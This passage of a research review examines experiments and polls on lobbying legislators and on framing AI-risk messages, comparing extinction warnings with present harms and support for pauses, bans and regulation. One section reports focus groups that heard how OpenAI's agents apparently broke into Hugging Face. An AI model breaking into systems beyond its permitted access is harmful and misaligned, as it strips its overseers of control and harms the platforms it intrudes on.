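| Trial | Messenger | Public support without briefing | Public support with briefing | Regression estimate, in points (standard error) |
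|---|---|---|---|---|
| South, 2016 | Advocate, in person | 16.3 per cent | 13.5 per cent | −1.2 (2.1) |
| South, 2016 | Staffer, in person | 16.3 per cent | 26.7 per cent | +4.0 (3.1) |
| North, 2016 | College lobbyist, by email | 2.9 per cent | 1.4 per cent | −1.4 (1.4) |
| North, 2017 | College lobbyist, by email and post | 3.4 per cent | 2.4 per cent | −0.9 (1.7) |
| North, 2018 | Association president, by email | 0 per cent | 0 per cent | 0.0 (0.0) |

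The lobbyists had no measurable effect in any of the trials. The regression estimate of the staffer's effect on cosponsorship is 4.0 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −2 to +10. The raw difference was larger, with cosponsorship more than 10 points higher among legislators the staffer briefed than among those who received no briefing.

The two figures differ because the random assignment happened to put two bills that were popular anyway disproportionately among those the staffer explained. Suppose, for example, that without any briefing 60 per cent of legislators would cosponsor a popular bill and 10 per cent would cosponsor an ordinary one. Average support would then be 15 per cent in a group where 10 per cent of the bills are popular and 20 per cent in a group where 20 per cent are, a 5-point gap unrelated to briefings. The regression is the better estimate because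 it avoids this problem by comparing briefed and unbriefed legislators on the same bill.

Camp and colleagues concluded that policy information can influence legislators, but that legislators are cautious about information from lobbyists. The 2016 trial alone supports this only weakly. The staffer's estimated effect was 5.2 points above the advocate's, but the standard error of that difference is nearly 4 points if the two estimates are treated as independent. Zelizer's earlier trial strengthens the case, because the staffer's effect there was clear and larger than the advocate's could plausibly have been. Even so, the evidence compares one staffer with one advocate, and the staffer may simply have been better at explaining bills.

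The null results from the northern state are also weaker evidence against lobbying than they seem. In the first two trials there, the lobbyist asked every legislator to post, and only the research report was assigned at random, so these trials measured the effect of adding a report to a request, not the effect of the request itself. Posting was also rare. In 2016, legislators posted in support of six of the 210 programmes for which they had received no report, and three of the 210 for which they had. The AI emails raised engagement by about a third. A similar increase on the 2.9 per cent posting rate without a report would be only about 1 percentage point, which is within the margin of error here. Some support was also private. One legislator replied to the lobbyist, "I am on board and talking to our Higher Ed Chair", which may have helped more than a tweet would.

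### Where the meeting takes place

A trial in California's legislature found a much larger effect from changing the meeting place. A lobbying firm randomly chose whether to request a meeting in a legislator's Capitol office, request one in a restaurant, or make no contact. In both places, the lobbyist asked the legislator or an aide for a social media post supporting a state policy. *Social Lobbying* (2022) reports that legislators asked to meet in a restaurant expressed support more often than those in the other two groups.

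The size of the effect is uncertain. In Good Authority's *When lobbyists and legislators socialize*, the researchers report an increase of more than 25 percentage points, while Camp and colleagues cite the same study for an increase of 12 points. The larger figure may cover only the legislators who attended a meeting, and the smaller one everyone assigned to a meeting. But that would mean only about half attended, and the researchers described attendance as quite high. California has 120 legislators, so each group had about 40, and an increase of 12 points corresponds to roughly five extra legislators and 25 points to roughly ten.

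A meal also lasts longer than an office meeting, has fewer interruptions and may put the guest in a better mood. The trial cannot show which of these differences mattered, or whether the goodwill lasted beyond a single post. The effect was weakest among legislators whose views were furthest from the interest group's.

### Messages from constituents

The best evidence that outreach can change legislators' votes comes from trials in which constituents contacted them. Daniel Bergan, now at Michigan State University, published a 2009 study of a campaign for smoke-free workplace bills in New Hampshire. He told the university's news site, MSUToday (2023), that emails from constituents increased legislators' support on critical votes.

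*Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015) reports a similar trial in Michigan in 2011, during a campaign for a law requiring schools to adopt policies against bullying. A consulting firm phoned voters, read them a short description of the bill, asked if they would tell their legislator to support it, and connected those who agreed directly to the legislator's office. The researchers randomly assigned legislators to a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls, or to none.

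Legislators assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. An effect of that size across Michigan's 110-seat House would add about 12 votes. The effect did not detectably depend on the legislator's party or the competitiveness of the district. Sixty-five calls did not seem to work better than 22, though dividing one legislature into four groups leaves little chance of detecting such a difference. Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, suggested that state legislators hear from so few voters on most issues that even a handful of calls may be enough to influence them. He expected smaller effects on more prominent or more partisan issues.

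The callers had no expertise to offer, but they showed legislators that some voters cared enough about bullying to call, which an ordinary poll does not show. Advocates for AI safety could test the same approach in state legislatures, though a bill to restrict AI development has far more organised opponents than a bill against bullying.

Yan (2020) directly compared phone calls from constituents with calls from an interest group's employee. According to Camp and colleagues' summary, a call from the employee made state legislators no more likely to support the group's legislation, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did persuade them. This fits the Michigan result, and it is a fairer comparison than Michigan against the northern colleges, where the state, issue, method of contact and outcome all differed.

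Legislators may also respond to a poll of their own district. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote*, surveyed voters during a 2008 special session in New Mexico and gave randomly chosen legislators the results for their districts. Those legislators were more likely to vote in line with local opinion. Advocates who try this risk losing a vote if the district turns out to oppose their bill.

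Getting legislators to look at such results may be difficult. *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla 2018) found in another field experiment that most state legislators did not care about learning public opinion, and misperceived it as a result. The two findings could both be right if legislators use local polls when they know the results but rarely seek them out. This limits the earlier suggestion that advocates could increase spending on prevention just by showing legislators what voters want. Also, the finding that 64 per cent of Americans wanted superhuman AI delayed or forbidden comes from a national poll, which does not measure opinion in a particular legislator's district.

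### Donors and access

Most advocates have to get a meeting before they can persuade anyone. Kalla and Broockman's *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* reports an experiment in which a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members who lived in the district. All of these members had given money to political campaigns, but the organisation randomly varied whether it described them as donors or only as constituents.

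According to Kalla and Broockman's summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, about 19 per cent of the groups described as donors met senior staff, compared with 5 per cent of those described as constituents. The organisation requesting the meetings did not mention large gifts or famous families. Using the word "donor" therefore led to about 14 more meetings with senior staff per hundred requests, a bigger improvement than most advocates could hope for from rewriting the rest of the email.

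The trial measured access and did not test whether the meetings changed anyone's mind. If small donors get more access, wealthy companies and their executives probably get even more in the debate over AI, whatever the merits of their case. The result also makes advocacy groups harder to compare, because a group that gets many meetings may have better-connected supporters rather than a better message.

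### Helping allies instead of converting opponents

These trials mostly treat lobbying as persuasion. In Hall and Deardorff's theory, lobbying is instead a subsidy that helps sympathetic legislators get more done without changing their opinions.

Suppose a legislator's office has 40 hours this month for new legislation. The member wants to advance a housing bill and an AI safety bill. Each would take 30 hours, and she cares slightly more about housing, so the AI bill waits. A safety group then offers a draft, a list of witnesses and a count of likely votes, which together save 20 hours. The AI bill now needs only 10 hours of the office's time, so both bills fit. The same offer would be no use to a member who opposes the AI bill, because he wouldn't work on it however little time it took.

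If the theory is right, lobbyists' help should produce more drafting, hearings and negotiation by their allies, and few new votes from opponents.

In two of the trials, outreach had more effect on likely allies, as the theory predicts. Zelizer estimated how likely each legislator was to support a bill from how often they had cosponsored the sponsor's other bills. The briefings made little difference to legislators who had rarely done so, but raised cosponsorship from 5.1 to 10.7 per cent among those with an average record. The restaurant meetings in California also worked best with legislators who had already taken positions close to the group's.

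But persuasion explains these results about as well. People tend to believe those who share their goals, and a legislator who is almost ready to sign needs less of a push than one who is strongly opposed. The bill with the drafting error is harder to explain as a subsidy, since the briefing apparently turned some likely supporters against it. The calls in Michigan are even harder to explain as one, because they saved nobody any work yet changed votes about equally in both parties. Hall and Deardorff do count political intelligence as part of the subsidy, but if every useful phone call counts as a subsidy, the theory becomes difficult to test.

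The null results for lobbyists are not a serious problem for the theory, because Camp and colleagues tested lobbyists on something they should be bad at if the theory is right. The lobbyists' information went to randomly chosen legislators, so the lobbyists could not concentrate on their allies. The measures were also already drafted, and the researchers counted only public declarations of support. Lobbying may matter more when members are writing a bill or deciding whether to hold a hearing on it.

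Records from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin show a similar pattern. Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement*, found that interest groups' positions strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda, but that lobbying did not win votes on the committees handling them. The lobbying was not randomly assigned, however, and groups may focus on bills they already expect to advance.

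Butler and Miller also found that lobbying predicted outcomes especially well when it opposed a bill. *Informational Lobbying*, a research review posted on an online forum, gives a 70 per cent probability that a dollar spent opposing a proposal achieves more than a dollar spent supporting one. The review describes the evidence on lobbying as considerably worse than the evidence in other areas of social science, so the 70 per cent figure is an informed guess. If opposition spending does achieve more, supporters of new AI rules need more resources than opponents to have the same influence.

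None of these trials tested the theory directly, which would require offering free expert help to a random half of the legislators who already support a cause, then counting the bills, amendments and hearings they produce. The trials also tended to leave out the people with the most control over the agenda. Zelizer excluded party leaders because they knew about the study, and the college lobbyist in the northern state would not risk letting random assignment decide whether to lobby them. The trials are therefore most informative about ordinary members, while a bill's fate often depends on a committee chair or a party leader.

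### No trial of a catastrophic warning

None of these trials tested a warning of catastrophe or a request for a pause. The AI emails came closest in subject, but they described wrongful arrests and competition with China and asked legislators only to read material and attend an event. The other trials involved familiar causes with little risk of disaster. Research on how legislators approach disaster preparedness has used other methods. For example, *Policy Entrepreneurs, Legislators, and Agenda Setting* (Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, 2019) surveyed state legislators about who shapes the agenda on disaster preparedness, which shows whom they believe they listen to.

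The trials therefore do not settle the main dispute about framing. Appeals to ethics and to competition attracted clicks equally well, but extinction is a stranger claim than either. It might attract more attention because it is alarming, or less because it sounds like science fiction. It might also attract more clicks but fewer cosponsors, in which case advocates who relied on a trial that counted only clicks would choose the wrong message. Experiments on citizens can suggest which outcome is more likely, but citizens, unlike legislators, do not have to defend their agreement with a warning to donors, colleagues and a party.

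A suitable trial would vary the warning separately from the request. Some offices would read about present harms and others about extinction. Within each group, half would be asked to support compulsory testing and half to support a pause. If the extinction message did badly only with the pause request, the policy would be the more likely problem, whereas if it did badly with both requests, the more likely problem would be the warning itself.

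State legislatures have enough offices for a trial to detect a small difference between two framings. Suppose that 5 per cent of offices would agree to a meeting after reading about extinction and 7 per cent after reading about present harms. With about 3,650 offices in each group, the standard error of the difference is roughly 0.6 points, so the trial would almost certainly detect a true gap of 2 points. In Congress, with about 267 offices in each group, the standard error would be 2 points, and the same gap could easily be due to chance. A trial that counted cosponsors would be harder to run, because each state would need a comparable bill.

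Advocates may have good reasons not to take part in a randomised trial. Those who believe that extinction is the main danger may be unwilling to send half of the country's legislators a message that leaves it out. A group with one chance to meet an influential committee chair will also want to choose its own message. But groups already send many emails and hold many meetings without a comparison group. Even if they kept their most important contacts out of the trial, they could randomise the first email to everybody else with little extra work.

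## Experiments on how AI risk is described to the public

The closest evidence on how to word a warning about AI comes from experiments with thousands of citizens, because no trial has tested such wording on legislators. The Michigan trial showed that legislators respond when constituents call them, so a message that moves citizens to act could influence legislators who never read it.

The studies use two methods that are easy to confuse. In a persuasion experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different messages, or none, and compare their subsequent opinions or actions. In a message test, people say which messages they find most convincing. Suppose 20 per cent of people would sign a petition unprompted, 26 per cent after reading about jobs, and 25 per cent after reading about extinction. The two messages are almost equally effective, but if nearly everyone finds the jobs message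 slightly more convincing, it will come out far ahead in a message test.

People are also unreliable judges of what will persuade them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a trial of online advertisements for talks by the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Focus groups had preferred polite requests, but when the researchers randomly assigned real users to see different versions, exhortations did better.

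### Whether extinction headlines distract from present harms

Critics of extinction warnings often object that they distract from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. In 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* wrote: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." *Big bang, low bar* treats their editorial as one of several attempts to dismiss the subject.

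Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the objection that warnings of existential risk draw attention away from the harms AI already causes. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American. Depending on their group, respondents read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Respondents then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

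The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating. The figures in brackets are p-values, adjusted for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold, three or four of them would look significant by chance alone.

| What respondents rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (<0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
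| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18 (<0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

A rise of 0.28 on a five-point scale is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one step while the rest stay put. That is a modest change, but five headlines are also little exposure. Respondents still considered present harms more likely than existential ones. They rated the impact of both as roughly equal, which is odd because human extinction should be near the top of any scale of impact, though some respondents may not have had extinction in mind.

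The best evidence of distraction is a fall of 0.42 points on a ten-point scale in Study 2, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Study 3 repeated the question with more people and found a slight rise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which rules out a fall as large as Study 2's. The unweighted average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points. Some distraction effect is therefore still possible, but it would be too small to justify the critics' alarm.

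*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in treating this experiment as proof that the distraction claim is untrue. Respondents could raise one rating without lowering another, but a committee with time for only two hearings has to choose. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" coming at the expense of present problems. *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't* adds that the extra attention might come from subjects unrelated to AI, and that worry about one AI harm might lead people to notice others. In Study 1, respondents' ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms rose, which fits that suggestion, although Study 3 didn't clearly confirm it.

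### Jobs, children and the ranking of 18 messages

For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to take an action such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Jobs and children ranked highest, and existential risk ranked lowest.

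The method, called maximum difference scaling, works as follows:

1. A respondent sees four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picks the most and the least compelling.
2. The respondent does this 15 times with different sets. Each message therefore appears about three times per person (15 × 4 / 18) and about 3,500 times in the whole survey.
3. The researchers turn the choices into a score. The simplest way is to subtract the number of "least" choices from the number of "most" choices and divide by the number of appearances. A message that appeared 3,500 times, with 1,200 "most" choices and 500 "least" choices, would score +0.2.

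Forcing people to choose between messages has an advantage over asking them to rate each one, because many people rate everything as important. But the scores are only relative. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores average zero however good or bad the messages are. They therefore don't show whether all 18 messages would persuade people or none would, and a low rank doesn't mean that a message backfires. Detecting a backfire requires a comparison group that reads no message, which a message test doesn't have.

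A theme's rank also depends on how well the researchers wrote three sentences. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the whole theme's score, which would otherwise have been about zero. Better messages might have helped existential risk too, although it came last or second to last in most demographic groups. It did best among 18- to 24-year-olds, where it ranked fourth of six.

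Jobs were the top-ranked theme, but people may take a warning about jobs seriously without contacting their legislators. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues had a strategy to promote. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI risk, and their co-authors work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. An earlier Seismic survey had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes. But the team takes the risk of extinction seriously and describes itself as part of the AI safety community, so it had no obvious reason to want the extinction theme to fail.

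They offer three psychological explanations for its failure. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They admit that nobody has directly tested these explanations on messages about AI. They also discuss a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war and affected public opinion. They reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. This is plausible, but it suggests that people can face a message about mass death if they can picture it.

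### Measuring what people do

A randomised trial provides stronger evidence against opening with extinction, because it compared people who had read about different harms. The Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, ran the trial in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults and measured their willingness to act. On the Lab's index, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, describes these results.

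Extinction came last in both Britain and the United States, under quite different methods, and that agreement is more persuasive than either result alone. But an index does not show how many more people acted. It could run from 100 down to 14 even if 30 per cent of people signed after reading about the environment and 25 per cent after reading about extinction. The Lab originally planned eight groups, according to Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. If the final trial kept to that, each group had about 430 people, and the margin of error on the difference between two signing rates near 25 per cent would be about 6 percentage points. Harms with similar scores could easily change places if the trial were repeated.

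The two studies got different results for jobs, which ranked first in America but well behind the environment in Britain. The American study didn't test environmental messages, which might have outranked jobs there too. People may also worry about losing work without wanting to campaign about it. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial, and people with a data centre nearby have someone to be angry with.

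Two of the essay's comparisons are less convincing. About 300 people marched in London in February 2026, in what *One year of PauseAI UK* calls the largest protest ever held solely about the risks of AI, while a petition against a single data centre in Pennsylvania gathered more than 1,800 signatures. But signing a petition takes far less time than marching, and the neighbours of a planned data centre have a realistic chance of stopping it. The essay also reports a Seismic finding that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic, instead describe such concern as steady at around 60 per cent. Differences between survey questions may explain the discrepancy, but the reported fall is not safe to rely on.

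More researchers could measure action directly. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments in which people discussed one of eight political issues with an AI model, then had the chance to sign a real British petition with their name and email address. The conversations raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points. A conversation of up to ten turns can answer a participant's particular doubts, so this result doesn't show what a headline can do. The same measure would work just as well for comparing arguments about extinction with arguments about jobs.

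### Fear, hope and belief in the remedy

For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger compared different tones for warning the public about AI catastrophe in an experiment with 1,200 Americans. She randomly assigned them to a control group or to one of three articles, each explaining how AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article described only the dangers, another stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

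The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk the most. Of those who read it, 9 per cent rated the existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 27 people compared with 6. The article also increased support for a six-month pause the most.

The evidence is weak for the common claim that hopeful messages build more support for regulation. The three articles Roniger tested, each with a different tone, all increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one increased it slightly more, but the difference could be due to chance. People who felt more fear were also more likely to support regulation, whichever article they had read. Roniger thinks the hopeful article did well because readers found it more credible and were more confident that regulation would work. She could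 not randomly assign credibility or confidence, so this explanation is a reasonable guess. She also warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and with only one article for each tone, some other difference between the articles may have affected the results.

Her results on fear fit a much larger body of research. In 2015 the psychologist Melanie Tannenbaum and her colleagues combined the results of 127 papers on fear appeals, mostly about health, covering more than 27,000 people. On average, a frightening message shifted attitudes, intentions or behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person who received one would score higher than about 61 per cent of those who did not. They found no conditions in which fear appeals backfired. The appeals worked better when they told people how to protect themselves, and when they asked for a single action instead of a lasting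 change of habit.

This counts against the idea that people reflexively reject any message about death. However, nobody can escape an AI catastrophe by changing their own habits, the way a smoker frightened of cancer can quit. The closest equivalent to quitting is a law the reader believes would work, together with a small one-off request such as a phone call to a legislator.

Warning people about AI's dangers might reduce their confidence in the proposed remedy. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, asked 97 Americans to read three articles about catastrophic and other large-scale harms from AI. Afterwards, the readers had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make AI safe. If other audiences react the same way, an advocate who frightens people and then proposes compulsory testing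 may make the proposal less convincing.

The finding about testing is uncertain, though, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the articles and compared readers only with their own earlier answers. If the later questions invited more doubt, confidence would have appeared to fall even if it had not. The finding about society doesn't have this problem, and the evidence for it is much stronger. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had changed than if they had not, compared with 37 times for testing. Readers' views about losing control of AI did not clearly change, which is surprising because the articles were about catastrophe.

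The main part of the same study tested two descriptions of AI on another 718 people. Some read that nobody fully understands how AI models "think", while others read a version without human terms like "think". The wording made almost no difference to their opinions. Advocates probably gain more from choosing what to tell people than from refining the wording.

### A lecture and a single victim

Experiments that use headlines and short articles may underestimate how much a longer argument can change people's views. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The event lasted about an hour and included counterarguments from the moderator, Kestin. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers that 89 audience members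 gave before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised theirs and two lowered it. The audience was unusual, since 93 per cent agreed before the talk that AI extinction risk should be a global priority. There was no control group, and some people may have felt obliged to agree with the speaker. But legislators at a briefing have also chosen to attend, and many of them are newcomers, so the study is a better guide to a briefing than to a national campaign.

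A story about one person can also make a distant danger easier to imagine. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment that Tabi Ward led with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. They read stories about dangers such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. Half of the stories followed a single victim, and the rest gave statistics about the scale of the problem. All the stories increased concern, but those about a victim increased it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid.

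The most compelling story, about the victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed, was the only one set in the future. The others drew on real news reports. This suggests that a danger's distance in time may matter less than whether the reader can picture someone suffering from it. Extinction is hard to describe this way, though an advocate could tell the story of one person caught up in a smaller disaster on the way to it. A gripping story about an unlikely event can mislead people about how likely it is, so more concern isn't always better. Legislators may react differently from the public. In Schiff and Schiff's emails to state legislative offices, stories did no better than facts.

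### What a real incident added

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which people turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The research firm held separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

In late July the script cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August round Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The firm reports that a danger participants had dismissed as conjecture now seemed real to them, and that conservatives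 grudgingly accepted some government regulation.

Focus groups are good at revealing which arguments people find confusing or suspicious, but they cannot show how many people a message persuades. Suppose each round had 20 conservatives, and the script convinced 10 of them in July and 15 in August. The increase would be 25 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −4 to +54. The firm also didn't randomly assign people to the two scripts. It recruited different groups weeks apart, while news of the incident was spreading, and it changed other parts of the script. For instance, it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, and it openly acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction.

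The result is still plausible. Conservatives may have suspected the executives' motives, as David Sacks did, and a break-in is harder to dismiss as self-promotion. The result also fits the history of focusing events. It is difficult for advocates to use, though, because they cannot produce a new incident whenever an old one fades from attention.

The July groups also supported the six policies in the script, including government tests and a compulsory off switch, whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. Robert Atkinson took a similar position at the April roundtable.

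### Small effects and opposing messages

Research on election advertising gives good reason to distrust any fixed formula for persuasion. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues analysed 146 experiments that American campaigns had run on 617 advertisements in the 2018 and 2020 elections, with more than 500,000 respondents. The effects were generally small. Some advertisements worked noticeably better than others, but the researchers found few features that reliably predicted which ones. Features that seemed to help in one election often didn't help in the next.

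Experts don't seem to be good at this either. In another study published that year, by David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and colleagues, political practitioners did barely better than chance at predicting which of several messages would persuade people. An AI safety group that relies on its instincts, or on a ranking from October 2025, will probably be wrong fairly often. It would do better to test several messages shortly before using them.

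Most experiments on AI messages also omit opposing messages. Outside an experiment, someone who reads that AI may end humanity will soon read that it may cure cancer, or that China will win if America slows down. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied such competition in 2007, using issues that included limits on urban growth. Strong arguments about protecting open space and about economic costs moved opinion in opposite directions when heard alone, but people who heard both ended up close to where they would have been if they had heard neither. A strong argument usually had more influence than a weak one, even when people heard the weak one repeatedly, and a weak argument presented alongside a strong opposing one sometimes pushed people away from the position it supported. In later work, they found that people who heard opposing arguments at different times tended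 to side with the most recent one.

An experiment without opponents probably overstates how well a message will work in a contested campaign. Engagious did play its groups an optimistic script about AI, and participants doubted the script's promises about health, food and the economy, but the industry could probably write a more persuasive one. Polls that include objections offer some further reassurance that support can withstand opposition. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found between 59 and 78 per cent support for federal oversight across eight differently framed questions, most of which offered a lighter-touch alternative.

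Party loyalty could matter more than any of these arguments. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) observe that AI is not yet a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies. If the parties take opposite sides on AI, many voters will judge a message by who delivers it, and results from 2024 and 2025 will poorly predict how they respond.

### Extinction first or present harms first

Some people, like the editors of *Nature*, want advocates to lead with present harms because they regard extinction as speculation and want the subject dropped. Others, like Trippenbach and colleagues, want the same because they think extinction, though a real danger, is a bad way to start the conversation. The distraction experiments are relevant to the first group's claims, and the rankings to the second group's.

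The strategic case for campaigning on AI's present harms rests on what voters already care about. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 84 per cent of voters agreed that losing control of AI was a serious risk that Congress should address. Questions that ask people to agree or disagree tend to inflate agreement, but even a much lower figure would mean that disbelief is not the main obstacle. Voters don't rank AI highly among their concerns, but they already care about their jobs and their children, so a campaign about those can draw on existing concern. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that laws prompted by present harms will also help against catastrophe. For example, a law that responds to a chatbot's role in a teenager's suicide might require safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers.

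*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives a British example of broad regulation growing from a narrow concern. The death of a teenager, Molly Russell, after Instagram showed her harmful content helped bring about the Online Safety Act, which ministers have since extended to AI chatbots. Privacy laws and environmental policy also had narrow beginnings. But these examples are hand-picked, and the essay describes the spillover to the most advanced AI as unproven.

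The best argument for leading with extinction is that people tend to get the law they asked for. Anger about chatbots may produce an age limit, and anger about data centres may produce a planning rule, but neither would make a more capable model safer. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge this danger. A legislator who has heard only about children and chatbots would have little reason to regulate a model that a company uses only internally, which is the kind of model that worries Amodei. An advocate who privately fears extinction but talks only about jobs may also lose a legislator's trust when the real motive comes out.

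Those who favor mentioning extinction can also argue that the public's reactions are the wrong test of what persuades legislators. The rankings measured what would make members of the public sign a petition or join a march, while a legislator's vote may depend on a half-hour conversation. ControlAI, a campaign group with a small staff, has spoken directly to British parliamentarians about extinction, and more than a hundred have publicly backed its campaign. The headline experiments also suggest that mentioning extinction does little harm, since it raised concern about catastrophe without clearly reducing concern about anything else.

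Supporters of the present-harms approach can answer that they would still mention extinction, but later in the message. The script that worked best for Engagious began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then covered the Hugging Face break-in, and then turned to catastrophe and the policies that might prevent it. Nobody has yet compared that order with its reverse in a randomised trial. Because catastrophe comes late in the script, a voter who sees only the first ten seconds of an advertisement, or an aide who reads only the first paragraph of an email, will get a message about jobs.

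The right order of arguments probably depends on what advocates are asking for. Legislators can support mandatory testing or incident reports because they worry about how chatbots affect teenagers, and the resulting law may also cover more dangerous systems if it is drafted broadly. But none of the harms AI causes today would justify a ban on superintelligence. Advocates who want a ban may open with jobs or children, but they can't expect a legislator's vote until they have persuaded that legislator that the risk of extinction is real.

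## How support differs between a pause, a ban, regulation and safety funding

Polls have found that majorities of Americans support a pause, a ban and binding rules, but many of the same people support all three. In a survey that made Americans choose, 63 per cent supported a ban when the alternative was no regulation, but 21 per cent did when the alternative was mandatory safeguards.

### The first polls on a pause

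Within weeks of the March 2023 open letter, the polling company YouGov asked one group of Americans whether they would "support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", and 58 per cent supported it. Support was 61 per cent in a second group, who first read about the technology leaders calling for a pause, and 60 per cent in a third, who also read an opposing view. The wording seems to have made almost no difference.

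The think tank Rethink Priorities found less support that April. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, estimated from a sample of 2,444 adults that 51 per cent supported a pause, 25 per cent opposed it and 20 per cent were neutral. They told respondents only that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, and added that others disagreed. Elsey and Moss think this more neutral wording may explain the lower figure. But YouGov's third group had read an opposing view too, so differences in the samples or answer options may also have mattered.

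Seventy per cent of the same respondents wanted a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, compared with 51 per cent who wanted a pause. Part of that 19-point gap comes from the answer options, because the pause question offered a neutral answer and the agency question offered only yes, no or don't know. Among those who took a side, 67 per cent backed the pause (51/76) and 77 per cent backed the agency (70/91), a gap of 10 points.

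Comparing support for requests across polls is riskier still. Three months earlier, Monmouth University had asked almost the same question about a federal agency, and only 55 per cent were in favour. Publicity about ChatGPT may have changed some minds. But if nearly identical questions can produce results 15 points apart, a similar gap between support for a pause in one poll and for a licensing scheme in another may have nothing to do with the policies.

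### A ban against rules, and a ban against nothing

In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter, ran its own poll of 2,000 adults on its proposal. Sixty-four per cent wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it was proven safe, 73 per cent wanted "slow, heavily regulated" development, and only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. At least 37 per cent therefore favoured both the pause and slow development (64 + 73 − 100). These views are consistent if the pause comes first, but a legislator cannot tell from the poll which policy these people would choose.

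The AI Policy Institute made people choose. It designed and ran its own survey of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, recruiting them from online panels. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) give the exact wording of three policies that it offered in pairs:

- No regulation: AI systems "would not be subject to regulatory requirements", and users would bear the responsibility for any illegal activity.
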